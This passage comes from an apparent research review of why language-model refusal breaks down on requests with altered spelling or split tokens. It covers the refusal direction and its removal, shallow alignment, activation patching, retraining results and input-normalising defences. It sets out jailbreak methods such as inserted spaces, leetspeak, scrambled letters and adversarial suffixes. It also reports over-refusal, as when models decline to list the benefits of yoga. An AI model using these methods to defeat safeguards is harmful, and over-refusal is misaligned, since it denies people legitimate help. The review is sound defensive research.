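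The researchers compared pairs of words that share a piece. Llama-2-7B rebuilds [po, or] well and [err, or] badly, and because the last piece is the same, any difference must come from the first. In the second layer, copying the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run closed 53 per cent of the gap between the two, and the model began to rebuild "poor". For [fo, lder] and [fo, od], which share the first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore passes a signal about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward sublayer combines it with the last piece to compose the word. In longer splits, the middle pieces relay the signal.

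Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families, within the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers. This is earlier than Kaplan and colleagues' peak, but Kaplan and colleagues measured when a vector resembles the finished word, whereas Busigin and Pinter measured when it contains enough information for later layers to finish the word.

Recovery depends heavily on where the split falls. Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into [ad, vanced] and [advance, d]. After [ad, vanced], the model predicts almost the same next tokens as after the whole word, including "technology". After [advance, d], it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The second split is worse even though it has the same number of tokens and keeps most of the word intact, so the number of fragments is a poor guide to the damage.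 The toy tokeniser's version of "gard3n" also ends in a single stray letter, which a model could misread in the same way. The space before the next word shows that the word has ended, but the vector at the last fragment can't use that information, because attention doesn't cover later tokens.

Across all the two-piece splits, the fifth that the model rebuilt best led to the same top prediction as the whole word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the worst fifth. The experiments covered only correctly spelled words that have their own token, so they don't show how well the same mechanism works on typos.

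### When recovery comes too late

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the most extreme split, in which every character is its own token. Each layer's recovery score is the share of a question's normal tokens that the researchers could read from that layer's activations. The table shows the best layer's score and the loss of accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

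| Model | Recovery score (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7 to 96.8 | 3.5 to 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1 to 55.4 | 2.3 to 9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9 to 71.2 | 30.8 to 35.8 |

The score is lenient because a token counts as recovered if it is among the five best matches at any position. A stricter version, limited to the word's own characters, gave slightly lower scores and the same overall pattern.

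Yang and colleagues tested whether the models need the recovered words by removing them. They took the vectors at a word's characters and subtracted the part that points towards that word in the output vocabulary. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly at all when they started in later layers. They did not report a control that removed unrelated words, so some of the sharp fall may come from altering the vectors, regardless of which word was removed.

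Another experiment blocked attention between the characters of "France" in a question asking for the country's capital. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, and "Rome" and "Berlin" were the next most likely answers. The model still processed the question as one about a capital city but could no longer reliably identify the country. Similarly, a model that fails to recover a safety-relevant word from its altered spelling might not identify what a harmful request is about.

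Llama-3.2-3B may have done so much worse than Qwen2.5-7B, despite its higher recovery scores, because it recovered words later. It recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers and most of the others in the middle and late layers, where removing them made little difference. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more words early and lost less accuracy. But early recovery can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B had a recovery pattern similar to Qwen's and lost 58.4 points on one test.

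Longer tokens were also harder to recover. Qwen recovered 86 per cent of two-character tokens but 39 per cent of those with five or more characters. Many safety words are long, so average recovery scores may overstate how well a model rebuilds them.

### Refusal as a direction

Even if the model rebuilds a word, that word still has to trigger a refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that, in 13 open chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the template tokens that follow the request. For each layer and position, they calculated

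r = μ − ν

where μ is the average activation for the harmful requests and ν the average for the harmless ones. They then chose the most effective r from these candidates.

Adding r to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying it could be dangerous. Removing r raised Qwen-7B's share of harmful answers on HarmBench from 7 to 79 per cent, while scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed. The result for Llama-2-7B depended on its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. After the removal, it gave harmful answers to 23 per cent of requests with its default safety instructions and 80 per cent without them.

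The researchers named the "refusal direction" only for its effect, and noted that it might instead represent something like harm or danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each. But steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes two other studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguished a harmfulness direction at the end of the request from a refusal direction at the tokens after it, and found that a jailbroken model may still internally mark a request as harmful.

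Altered spelling could therefore break the process at either of two points. If the model never rebuilds the safety word, it may not detect that the request is harmful. Or it may detect the harm, but the signal may be too weak to produce a refusal. Only the second failure fits the training-gap argument, according to which the model understands the fragments.

Arditi and colleagues suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model by adding a string of characters found by search after each of 128 harmful requests. The string reduced activation along the direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. The attention heads (parallel units within attention) that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the string. The experiment used one string on one model and did not alter the spelling of the requests.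 But it shows that refusal depends on the information these heads take from the request's tokens, and altered spelling changes those tokens.

### Refusal in the first words of the answer

Safety training also concentrates refusal at the start of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. "Shallow" refers to the position in the answer, not the layer of the network.

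Researchers compared the next-token probabilities of chat models and their base versions on prepared harmful answers to 330 requests. The probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. When they began the answer with the first few tokens of a harmful reply, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to more than 50 per cent.

Even a base model can look safe if its answers begin with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. Forcing its answers to start with a refusal phrase cut the rate to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. Pretraining had already taught the model that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training can get most of its effect by changing only how an answer begins.

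Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training takes this shortcut. People who write example answers don't naturally begin with harmful advice and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises the text that would follow one.

If a model has not detected the danger by its first word, its safety training therefore has little effect on the rest of the answer, even if the danger becomes obvious there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports results that fit this. The researchers took the label that normally opens the model's turn and inserted it in the middle of an answer. Activations at the label separated harmful from harmless text much more clearly than activations at the answer's own tokens. The model's activations thus contained a signal of harm that did not affect its answer.

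Training can also extend refusal further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with standard DPO on three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged method suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as DPO. It also made the models more resistant to attacks that force the opening of an answer, but the comparison did not test altered spelling.

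### Which layers produce refusal

Li and colleagues tried to find the layers where fragmentation disrupts refusal. They began by splitting the logit gap into contributions from each layer. The final scores come from multiplying the last vector by each word's output vector, so a layer pushes towards refusal when its update points along

d = W_refusal − W_compliance

where the two terms are the output vectors of the highest-scoring refusal word and the highest-scoring compliance word. The layers' contributions added up to 65 to 87 per cent of the gap.

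Most layers pushed towards compliance, but a few late ones outweighed them. In Qwen-3-4B, the last layer, layer 35, contributed +53 by itself. Li and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal lies in roughly the last 30 per cent of the layers.

They then inserted spaces into 20 requests per model and used activation patching to find which layers' normal activations were most effective at restoring refusal. The table compares the two methods' results.

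| Model | Layers in model | Layers that push towards refusal | Strongest layers in patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 36 | 28 to 35 | 19 (38%), 23 (26%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 22 to 26 | 19 (30%), 15 (16%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 24 to 30 | 34 (over 100%), 16 (17%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 20 to 31 | 14 (23%), 13 (18%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 22 to 31 | 9 (20%), 12 (15%) |

Nine of the ten strongest patching layers come before the range that the decomposition found for the same model, and the tenth comes after it. The percentages are uncertain by about 16 to 21 points either way, so the exact ranking means little. Still, the patching results do not support the claim that the disruption is confined to the late layers. An appendix gives another list of safety layers, which starts at layer 16, halfway through the network, for Llama and Mistral.

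The two methods probably give different results because they measure different things. The direction d represents a choice between two output words, so the decomposition finds the layers that produce the answer's first word. An earlier layer may already have determined whether the model will refuse. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search because a direction found there might simply stop the model from writing "I" or "As", and they wanted one that represented something more general. Li and colleagues say their work traces what disrupts Arditi and colleagues' direction, but they measured d.

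### A patching profile that runs backwards

The appendix also reports how much of the gap returned when the researchers patched each layer. According to their description, they took the run with inserted spaces and replaced the vector at the answer position (where the model is about to produce its first word) with the vector from the normally spelled run. They then calculated

restoration = (patched gap − gap with spaces) / (normal gap − gap with spaces)

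A restoration of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 100 per cent means that it brought back the whole gap.

This procedure should produce a curve that rises with depth. At the start of the network, the answer position contains only a template token, which is the same in both runs, so replacing its vector should have almost no effect. After the last layer, the vector at this position determines the scores for the first word, so replacing it must account for the whole gap. The published figures instead decrease with depth, as these averages for groups of four layers show.

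| Model | Layers 1–4 | Layers 13–16 | Layers 17–20 | Layers 21–24 | Layers 25–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 61% | 15% | 8% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 105% | 73% | 17% | 7% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 104% | 80% | 45% | 24% | 12% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 47% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93% | 90% | 84% | 77% | 21% |

The figures would make sense if the researchers had patched in the opposite direction, from the run with spaces into the normal one, and reported how much of the gap remained. They would also make sense if the patch had replaced the activations of the request rather than those at the answer position. The published description matches neither, so the error could be in the text, the code or the table.

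With either correction, the fall would mark the layers where the information that determines the answer's first word reaches the answer position. This happens about halfway through Llama, Mistral and Gemma, a little later in Qwen-3-4B, and near the end of Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama and Qwen-3-4B, the fall also includes the layers that Li and colleagues ranked strongest. The simplest reading is that the middle layers carry information from the request to the answer position, and the late layers turn it into a first word. That reading is only as reliable as the corrected figures, which come from about ten requests per model.

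Typos might be particularly harmful if the model recovers the intended words too late. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, the recovery of misspelled words in Llama-2-7B peaked around layer 15 of 32. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B seems to depend on information collected at about the same depth. If the same is true of Llama-2-7B, it may recover some words only after it has begun to determine its answer. This is still a hypothesis to test, because the two measurements come from different models.

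### Differences between model families

Li and colleagues found two patterns among their five models. In the Qwen and Gemma models, a single layer could close much of the gap, while in Llama and Mistral the effect was spread over many layers. They noted that Llama and Mistral both use SentencePiece, a software library for building tokenisers, so the tokeniser might explain the difference.

The SentencePiece label is doubtful for Llama-3.1, whose tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, like GPT-4o's. The label may be left over from Llama 2, for which Busigin and Pinter list SentencePiece. Even where the label is right, SentencePiece is a poor basis for the comparison because it can build different kinds of tokeniser. Busigin and Pinter list it with BPE for Llama 2 and with Unigram for Gemma 2. If Gemma 3 still uses SentencePiece, the library appears in both of Li and colleagues' groups.

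The two patterns are uncertain. The strongest layer restored 30 per cent of the gap in Qwen-2.5-7B and 23 per cent in Llama, a difference well within the margin of error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to separate the effect of the tokeniser from that of training, and present the patterns only as a description of their sample.

Li and colleagues also measured attention from the answer position to the safety words. After they inserted spaces, this attention fell by 11 to 29 per cent in the late layers of the Qwen and Gemma models but rose by 9 per cent in Llama and 18 per cent in Mistral. The logit gap collapsed in all five models. They infer that the feed-forward sublayers carry much of the safety signal. Alternatively, the amount of attention may matter less than the content it transmits. In Busigin and Pinter's experiments, almost all the signal between fragments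 was in the content that attention copied, and changing the attention pattern had a negligible effect.

### Testing recovery and refusal together

The three recovery studies did not measure refusal, and Li and colleagues did not measure word recovery inside the model, so these studies do not show whether refusal fails on the same inputs as word recovery.

Busigin and Pinter's work offers a way to test the connection between rebuilding split words and refusal. They could predict whether a model would rebuild a split word from its early layers alone, with an AUC of 0.97 for words in ordinary sentences. Researchers could split the safety words in a set of harmful requests in many different ways, use this predictor to score each split, and record whether the model refused. For a fair comparison, they would use splits of the same word into the same number of tokens, like the two versions of "advanced".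 They would need to validate the score separately for typos, because Busigin and Pinter developed it on correctly spelled words.

If refusal failed mainly on badly rebuilt words, the main problem would be that the model had not recognised the danger. If the training-gap argument is right, refusal should also fail on many words that the model has rebuilt well. If refusal instead requires the model to rebuild a word more completely than answering does, the most useful harmful answers should come from words that the model has only partly rebuilt.

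## What safety data contain, and what retraining achieves

According to the training-gap argument, safety training includes little or no fragmented text, and adding such text should teach a model to refuse harmful requests with altered spelling while still answering harmless ones. Li and colleagues tested both claims by searching public safety data for fragmented requests, then retraining chat models on their own altered requests.

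### A scan of 30,000 examples

The team scanned 30,000 examples from three public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, with three detectors. The first flags a word of at least four characters if it has a digit somewhere in the middle and is at least 15 per cent digits. The second flags four or more consecutive fragments of one to three letters each if at least half are not common short words. The third flags a word of five or more letters if its case changes at least twice. The scan found no intentionally fragmented requests.

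The team tested the detectors by altering 270 requests and measuring the percentage detected. It altered the requests at three strengths, which for spaces were 3, 6 and 10 per request.

| Alteration | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits for letters | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Odd capitals | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Inserted spaces | 30 | 53 | 100 |

Li and colleagues argue that the missed cases matter little, because the random attacks that reliably weaken refusal use at least ten spaces. But one example in their paper needed only eight well-placed spaces to turn the logit gap negative.

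The check also used only the kinds of alteration that the detectors are designed to find. The published rules would miss several other spellings of "garden", for example.

| Spelling | Flagged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| gard3n | yes | one digit in six characters is 17 per cent |
| gard3ner | no | one digit in eight characters is 12.5 per cent |
| gArden | yes | the case changes twice |
| gadren | no | no detector covers swapped letters |
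| ga rden | no | there are too few short fragments in a row |

The scan's most important omission is scrambled letters, because in the team's tests of random changes on Qwen-3-4B, scrambling turned the logit gap negative more often than any other kind of change. The detectors also miss most ordinary typos, and HH-RLHF probably contains some, because people typed its conversations. The scan is good evidence that the three datasets contain no heavy obfuscation of three particular kinds, but it does not show that all their text is clean.

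The count of zero probably also depends on some human judgement. In a separate sample of 500 examples, the detectors raised one false alarm, over an acronym. At that rate, the full scan would have raised about 60 false alarms. The published rules would also flag ordinary words such as "YouTube" and "20th". The team presumably excluded such cases as unintentional.

PKU-SafeRLHF was also a poor source of refusals. In a pilot experiment, the team fine-tuned models on the preferred answers from 30,000 of its examples, and they refused only 8 to 17 per cent of harmful requests. The preferred answer is the less harmful of two, and it often partly answers the request. The chat models in these experiments normally refuse far more often, so they probably learned to refuse from rather different data.

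### Datasets that include altered spelling

Public safety data may lack difficult requests in general. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to list the jailbreak tactics in samples of 500 requests from HH-RLHF and two other training sets. GPT-4 found about two tactics per request, compared with more than six in adversarial requests real users had sent to chatbots. The researchers then released WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 requests with answers. Its attacks combine tactics from those real chats. Common themes include role play and fictional characters, which concern wording, and "coded language", which may include some altered spelling.

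Later training data also concentrate on wording. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) retrained Google's Gemma and Gemini models on 830 to 1,330 examples. It describes three ways of disguising harmful requests: role play, adding text before or after the request, and hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones.

Misspelled requests appear in some training data. SORRY-Bench, a public test set, contains 440 unsafe requests and 20 rewritten versions of each, including one with misspellings. *MAGIC* (2026) lists SORRY-Bench among its datasets for supervised fine-tuning. But MAGIC trains an attacking model alongside a defending one, so the misspelled examples may have been used to train the attacker rather than to teach the defender to refuse.

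The clearest examples of altered text in safety data come from guard models, separate classifiers that check requests and answers for harm. *AprielGuard* (2025) added typos, leetspeak and other character noise to its training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guard model for Russian and English, used 38,729 altered examples, about 8 per cent of its training set. Its eight methods of altering text include random capitals, invisible characters and typing with the wrong keyboard layout. The altered examples include both safe and harmful text, so the classifier cannot treat odd spelling alone as a sign of danger.

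Other datasets use altered spelling only for testing. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish dataset for guard models, has typos and swapped characters in a test set of 900 examples but not in its 6,487 training examples. Maddula published the altered requests from the tests described earlier, but without answers that a model could learn from, and under terms that restrict them to research and evaluation.

Developers therefore know about altered spelling, and some train classifiers on it. It is unknown whether the companies behind the main chat models also use it in safety training. As *WildTeaming at Scale* points out, they keep their safety data private even when they release a model's weights. Li and colleagues accept that their three datasets are only stand-ins for this private data.

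Geh and colleagues found weak evidence that private safety data contain more attacks than the public sets do. Their retokenised requests worked less well on Llama 3 after they added text from other known jailbreaks. They suggest that Llama 3 may have learned to resist those jailbreaks in safety training, whether or not Meta intended it. However, this evidence concerns the added text, and the model remained vulnerable to unusual tokens.

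### Retraining on altered requests

For the second test, Li and colleagues trained 55 new versions of their five chat models, most of them based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They also compared normally spelled training data with data that included altered requests.

The harmful requests came from PKU-SafeRLHF and AdvBench. After the pilot, the team replaced the original answers with clear refusals written by GPT-4o. In the altered condition, they changed the spelling of half the harmful requests with inserted spaces, digits, scrambled letters and similar methods. For DPO, the chosen answer was a refusal, and the rejected one was a harmful answer the model itself had given to an altered request. Most training sets had 200, 500 or 1,000 examples, and in many, half the examples were ordinary helpful ones.

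The researchers used LoRA, a method that keeps each of a model's original weight matrices fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The two thin matrices are called an adapter. At the team's setting (rank 16), the adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 131,072 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

They then tried up to 200 random alterations of each of 200 HarmBench requests on each version, and counted answers that were at least partly harmful. To measure over-refusal, they used the 250 safe prompts from XSTest in normal spelling. The table gives percentages for versions trained on 1,000 examples that included altered requests. Half of the examples were helpful.

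| Model | Attack success before | After DPO | After SFT | Over-refusal before | After DPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0 | 35.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 66.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 30.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0 | 18.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 32.4 |

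SFT made Llama and Gemma much harder to attack, but both then refused two thirds of the safe prompts. On Mistral, SFT lowered attack success by only 4.5 points and nearly tripled over-refusal, although Li and colleagues say that it closed the gap there too. The two Qwen models gave few harmful answers to begin with, so neither method had much to improve.

On Llama, over-refusal rose with the amount of training, from 8.4 per cent after SFT on 200 examples to 23.6 per cent after 500 and 66.8 per cent after 1,000. Training on 200 examples reduced attack success from 37 to 29.5 per cent with almost no increase in over-refusal, so a modest selective repair may be possible.

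DPO barely changed over-refusal on any model, and it produced a sizeable drop in attack success only on Mistral. To check that result, the team trained Mistral four more times on a smaller set of 438 preference pairs, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, between runs. Attack success was 20, 22, 25 and 37 per cent, an average of 26 against the original 35. Over-refusal stayed between 11.2 and 11.6 per cent.

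Three of those four runs look like the selective repair expected under the training-gap argument. But all the Mistral runs included altered requests, so they do not show whether the same training with normal spelling would have worked as well. The improvement also did not carry over to other models. With larger sets of preference pairs, Llama averaged 40.8 and then 35.8 per cent, compared with 37 originally, and Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 12.7 per cent, compared with 8 originally.

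Differences of this size are also hard to measure. Li and colleagues gave 200 answers from four Llama set-ups to three judge models, whose grades matched on 71 per cent of the 180 answers that all three graded successfully. Depending on the judge, estimates ranged from 24 to 42 per cent for the DPO version and from 6 to 14 per cent for the SFT version. By majority vote, the DPO version was slightly worse than the original model (36 against 32 per cent).

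The large effect of SFT on Llama does not depend on the choice of judge. Mistral's average improvement of 9 points is less certain, because Li and colleagues advise against reading much into differences below 10 points. They did not check the judges against human raters.

### Selective repair or general refusal

A model can resist altered requests because it recognises them as harmful, or because it has become more inclined to refuse everything. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues introduced a pair of measures, Conv-Harm and Conv-Benign. Both use the search described earlier, which inserts spaces until the logit gap turns negative:

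Conv = requests whose gap the search turns negative / requests whose gap is positive at first

Conv-Harm applies this to 50 harmful requests, and Conv-Benign to 50 safe XSTest prompts, counting only the safe prompts on which the model already leans towards refusal at the first word. After a selective repair, spaces should rarely remove the refusal signal from harmful requests, so Conv-Harm should fall while Conv-Benign stays about the same. If both fall, the model has become harder to move away from refusal whatever the request. The researchers call a fall of at least 30 points on both measures a global collapse.

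The next table shows both measures before and after SFT, for the same versions as in the previous table.

| Model | Conv-Harm before | After | Conv-Benign before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 10.0 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0 | 22.0 | 95.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.8 | 36.0 | 76.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 78.7 | 55.1 | 63.6 | 66.7 |

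Llama, Mistral and Gemma clearly collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B also passed the threshold for collapse, but by less than the margin of error. None of the DPO versions collapsed. The researchers repeated the test with digits in place of letters on some versions, and the Mistral and Gemma results held.

Qwen-3-4B is a partial exception. Its Conv-Harm fell by 24 points while its Conv-Benign hardly changed, as expected from a selective repair. But attack success fell by only one point, or two requests out of 200, and over-refusal rose from 8.0 to 13.6 per cent. SFT may have made the first-word signal more robust without making the model noticeably safer.

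The Mistral results show even more clearly that the first-word signal and harmful answers can change separately. SFT reduced Conv-Harm from 94 to 22 per cent but attack success only from 35 to 30.5 per cent. After the four DPO runs, Conv-Harm was still between 86 and 92 per cent, yet three of the resulting models gave far fewer harmful answers than the original model.

Conv-Benign also measures only indirectly whether a retrained model still answers misspelled harmless requests, because it checks only the scores for the first word of the answer. The over-refusal test uses normal spelling, so it doesn't cover them either. Reading the retrained models' answers to such requests would be a direct test. The margins of error for changes in Conv-Benign are also wide, up to about 30 points either way.

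### Whether altered requests were necessary

Li and colleagues conclude that the missing data are "necessary but not sufficient" for a repair. To show that altered requests are necessary, they would need a repair that works with them and fails without them. On Llama, however, SFT had much the same effect with or without altered requests. Both rows in the table come from 1,000 examples, half of them helpful.

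| Harmful requests in training | Change in Conv-Harm | Change in Conv-Benign | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half with altered spelling | −55 | −68 | 66.8 |
| All with normal spelling | −49 | −55 | 67.6 |

Training on normal spelling alone was enough to produce the collapse. Qwen-2.5-7B likewise reached 31.6 per cent over-refusal after training on normal spelling and 32.4 per cent after training on altered requests. Another version of that model, trained on 500 examples with normal spelling, showed the same apparently selective pattern as Qwen-3-4B, with Conv-Harm falling by 24 points and Conv-Benign rising by 2. Most of SFT's effect in these experiments therefore seems to come from extra practice at refusing, whatever the spelling.

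Other work also suggests that refusal can partly carry over to kinds of request absent from training. *WildTeaming at Scale* found that training on direct harmful requests improved resistance to disguised ones, and vice versa, although training on both worked best. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained models to draft an answer and then check it for safety. Adding more types of jailbreak to the training data improved resistance to two types that the data did not contain. These results mostly concern changes of wording, so they may not hold for altered spelling.

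The conclusion that training on altered requests is not sufficient holds only for this way of training. The team altered only harmful requests, so every altered request in the data was paired with a refusal. A model could do well in training by learning to refuse any request with odd spelling, and nothing in the data would correct it.

Since over-refusal rose just as much with normal spelling, the data probably also lacked harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *STAR-1* (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests and found that they over-refused. It then used GPT-4o to turn those requests into harmless ones with a similar structure, and kept 915 of them. When these were added to the training data, the share of safe XSTest prompts that the models did not refuse rose from 68.9 to 78.1 per cent, averaged over two models. WildJailbreak also includes harmless requests that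 resemble its direct and disguised harmful ones, to limit over-refusal.

A fairer test would therefore include harmful and harmless requests on similar subjects, each in normal and altered spelling. One copy of the model would train on all four kinds, and another would train on the same requests, all in normal spelling. If only the first copy learned to refuse misspelled harmful requests while answering misspelled harmless ones, that would be good evidence that the altered examples were necessary.

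### Random tokenisation during training

Another approach leaves the text unchanged and varies how the tokeniser splits it. In training, a model might receive "garden" as [garden] in one example, [gar, den] in another and [g, ar, den] in a third. Because the text stays the same, developers can apply this to harmful and harmless requests alike, so that unusual tokens don't predict refusal in the training data.

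Steger and colleagues tested this on the questions described earlier about letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered 94 per cent correctly with canonical tokens but only 6.1 per cent with the worst tokenisation a search could find. After fine-tuning on evenly sampled tokenisations, accuracy under the same kind of search was 69.6 per cent.

StochasTok, the existing method that did worse against such searches, repeatedly splits a token into two smaller ones. In Steger and colleagues' example, it cannot turn "revolution" into [re, vol, ution], because the first split would have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. The researchers' own methods can produce this tokenisation because they sample evenly from all those with a given number of splits.

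In a very small model of 50 million parameters, random tokenisation in pretraining alone gave only mild protection, and adding it to fine-tuning gave much more. The researchers also tested a method without training, in which they placed ten solved examples with randomly split words in the prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then answered about 81 per cent of randomly split letter questions correctly, compared with 70 per cent when the examples had canonical tokens. Gains on general multiple-choice tests were smaller.

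These experiments did not measure refusal. The closest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who trained a model on ordinary instruction examples with an added space token. This made the model much less vulnerable to an appended space. The result suggests that training on unusual tokens can strengthen refusal even without new examples of refusing, but they tested only one model and one kind of token.

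The amount of training data may have limited Li and colleagues' results more than the size of their adapters did. Steger and colleagues also used a LoRA adapter for the 1-billion-parameter model, and it learned to handle unusual tokens. They trained on 10,000 examples, each in ten random tokenisations, whereas most of Li and colleagues' runs used 1,000 examples or fewer. However, Steger and colleagues' task, answering questions about letters, is much narrower than refusal.

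Even if random tokenisation made refusal more robust, it might not be enough for misspellings. "Gard3n" contains a character that "garden" does not, so no way of splitting "garden" produces the tokens of "gard3n". The model would learn to process words split into pieces but would still have to identify which word the altered letters represent.

### Safety in pretraining

Geh and colleagues blame the small scale of safety training compared with pretraining, so they suggest that a full solution might require developers to include safety in pretraining. They did not test this, but other researchers have since trained models this way.

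*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular reflections on safety to pretraining. In a test before any fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 9.89 per cent of the time on an ordinary base model and 2.92 per cent on one trained with reflections. A variant of the method reduced this to 1.01 per cent. So pretraining can make a model safer before it has seen any of the usual safety examples.

Over-refusal can also occur with this approach. The same paper reports that SafeLM, an earlier model with safety in its pretraining, tended to refuse harmless requests. It refused to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and to design an advertisement for nappies.

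*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) tested how well several versions of safety pretraining survive the removal of the refusal direction, using 100 prompts for each version. The version that combined rephrased text, examples of refusal and special tags held up best and still refused most harmful prompts. Adding only the tags or only the refusals to the rephrased text also reduced the loss of refusals. An ordinary model, SmolLM2, refused far fewer harmful prompts than before, and versions with none of the three elements also refused fewer. Combining all three elements seems to make refusal depend less on a single direction.

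That might also help with altered spelling, if fragments weaken the one signal an ordinary model relies on. But none of these tests used misspelled requests or non-canonical tokens. Ordinary web text contains many misspellings, but the safety material that developers add to it may contain as few as the examples they use later. If so, moving safety training into pretraining would add safety data without necessarily covering altered spelling.

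## Repairs outside the trained weights

Developers can also try to fix the failure without retraining the model. They can clean up a request before the model receives it, block it with a separate program, or have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Each method acts on a different step between the typed text and the refusal, so whether it works is evidence about which step goes wrong.

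### Retokenising the input

A service that accepts token numbers can convert them to text and tokenise it again, which turns [peng, uin] back into [p, enguin]. Geh and colleagues call this defence obvious but say it is complete only if no two tokens stand for the same text, which is untrue of most deployed models. In Gemma 2, for example, tokens 330 and 235317 both spell "q". They counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

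These duplicates shouldn't weaken the defence. Converting token 330 to "q" loses the information about which of the two tokens the user sent, but the tokeniser always gives the same text the same tokens, so either duplicate produces the canonical sequence. Most of the pairs in Gemma 2 are probably harmless for another reason. Half of the 256 byte values do not form a character by themselves, and software shows each of them as the same placeholder symbol. Those 128 bytes alone make 8,128 pairs (128 × 127 / 2).

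Retokenising does nothing about misspellings, because typed text already has its canonical tokens.

### Normalising the spelling

To repair a misspelling, a program has to change the text itself, for example by making everything lowercase or turning digits back into letters. Li and colleagues tried this on requests where altered spelling had removed the refusal signal. The table shows the percentage of cases in which normalising the text brought the signal back.

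| Model | Digits for letters | Odd capitals | Inserted spaces | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100* | 100 | 0* | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 | 80 | 33* | 45 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 77 | 75 | 0 | 55 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60 | 80 | 0 | 44 |

(* Three cases or fewer.)

Simple rules can reverse most digit substitutions and altered capitals because the changed character usually shows which letter it replaced. But some characters are ambiguous. For example, 1 can stand for i or l in leetspeak, so a program that always reads it as i will correct "g1rl" but turn "wor1d" into "worid".

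An inserted space is much harder to remove, because the space in "gar den" is the same character as the space in "the garden". Deleting every space would run the sentence together. A program therefore needs a dictionary to decide which spaces to delete, and sometimes the context as well, since "to get her" and "together" are both correct English.

Li and colleagues take these results as evidence that refusal depends on tokenisation rather than meaning. The results show that refusal depends on the form of a request, because a person would read the altered and normalised versions the same way. But normalising restores the spelling and the tokens together, so it can't show which of the two refusal depends on. The zeros for spaces can't show this either, because they mean only that the program failed to repair the text.

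Normalising can also damage harmless requests. Lowercasing turns "US" into "us", and a careless digit rule turns "3 eggs" into "e eggs".

### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of a request, changes random characters in each, and refuses if most of the copies lead to a refusal. This suits attacks that rely on an exact string of characters, because a few random changes will break the string. It is an odd remedy for altered spelling, because the training-gap argument implies that the added errors should weaken refusal further.

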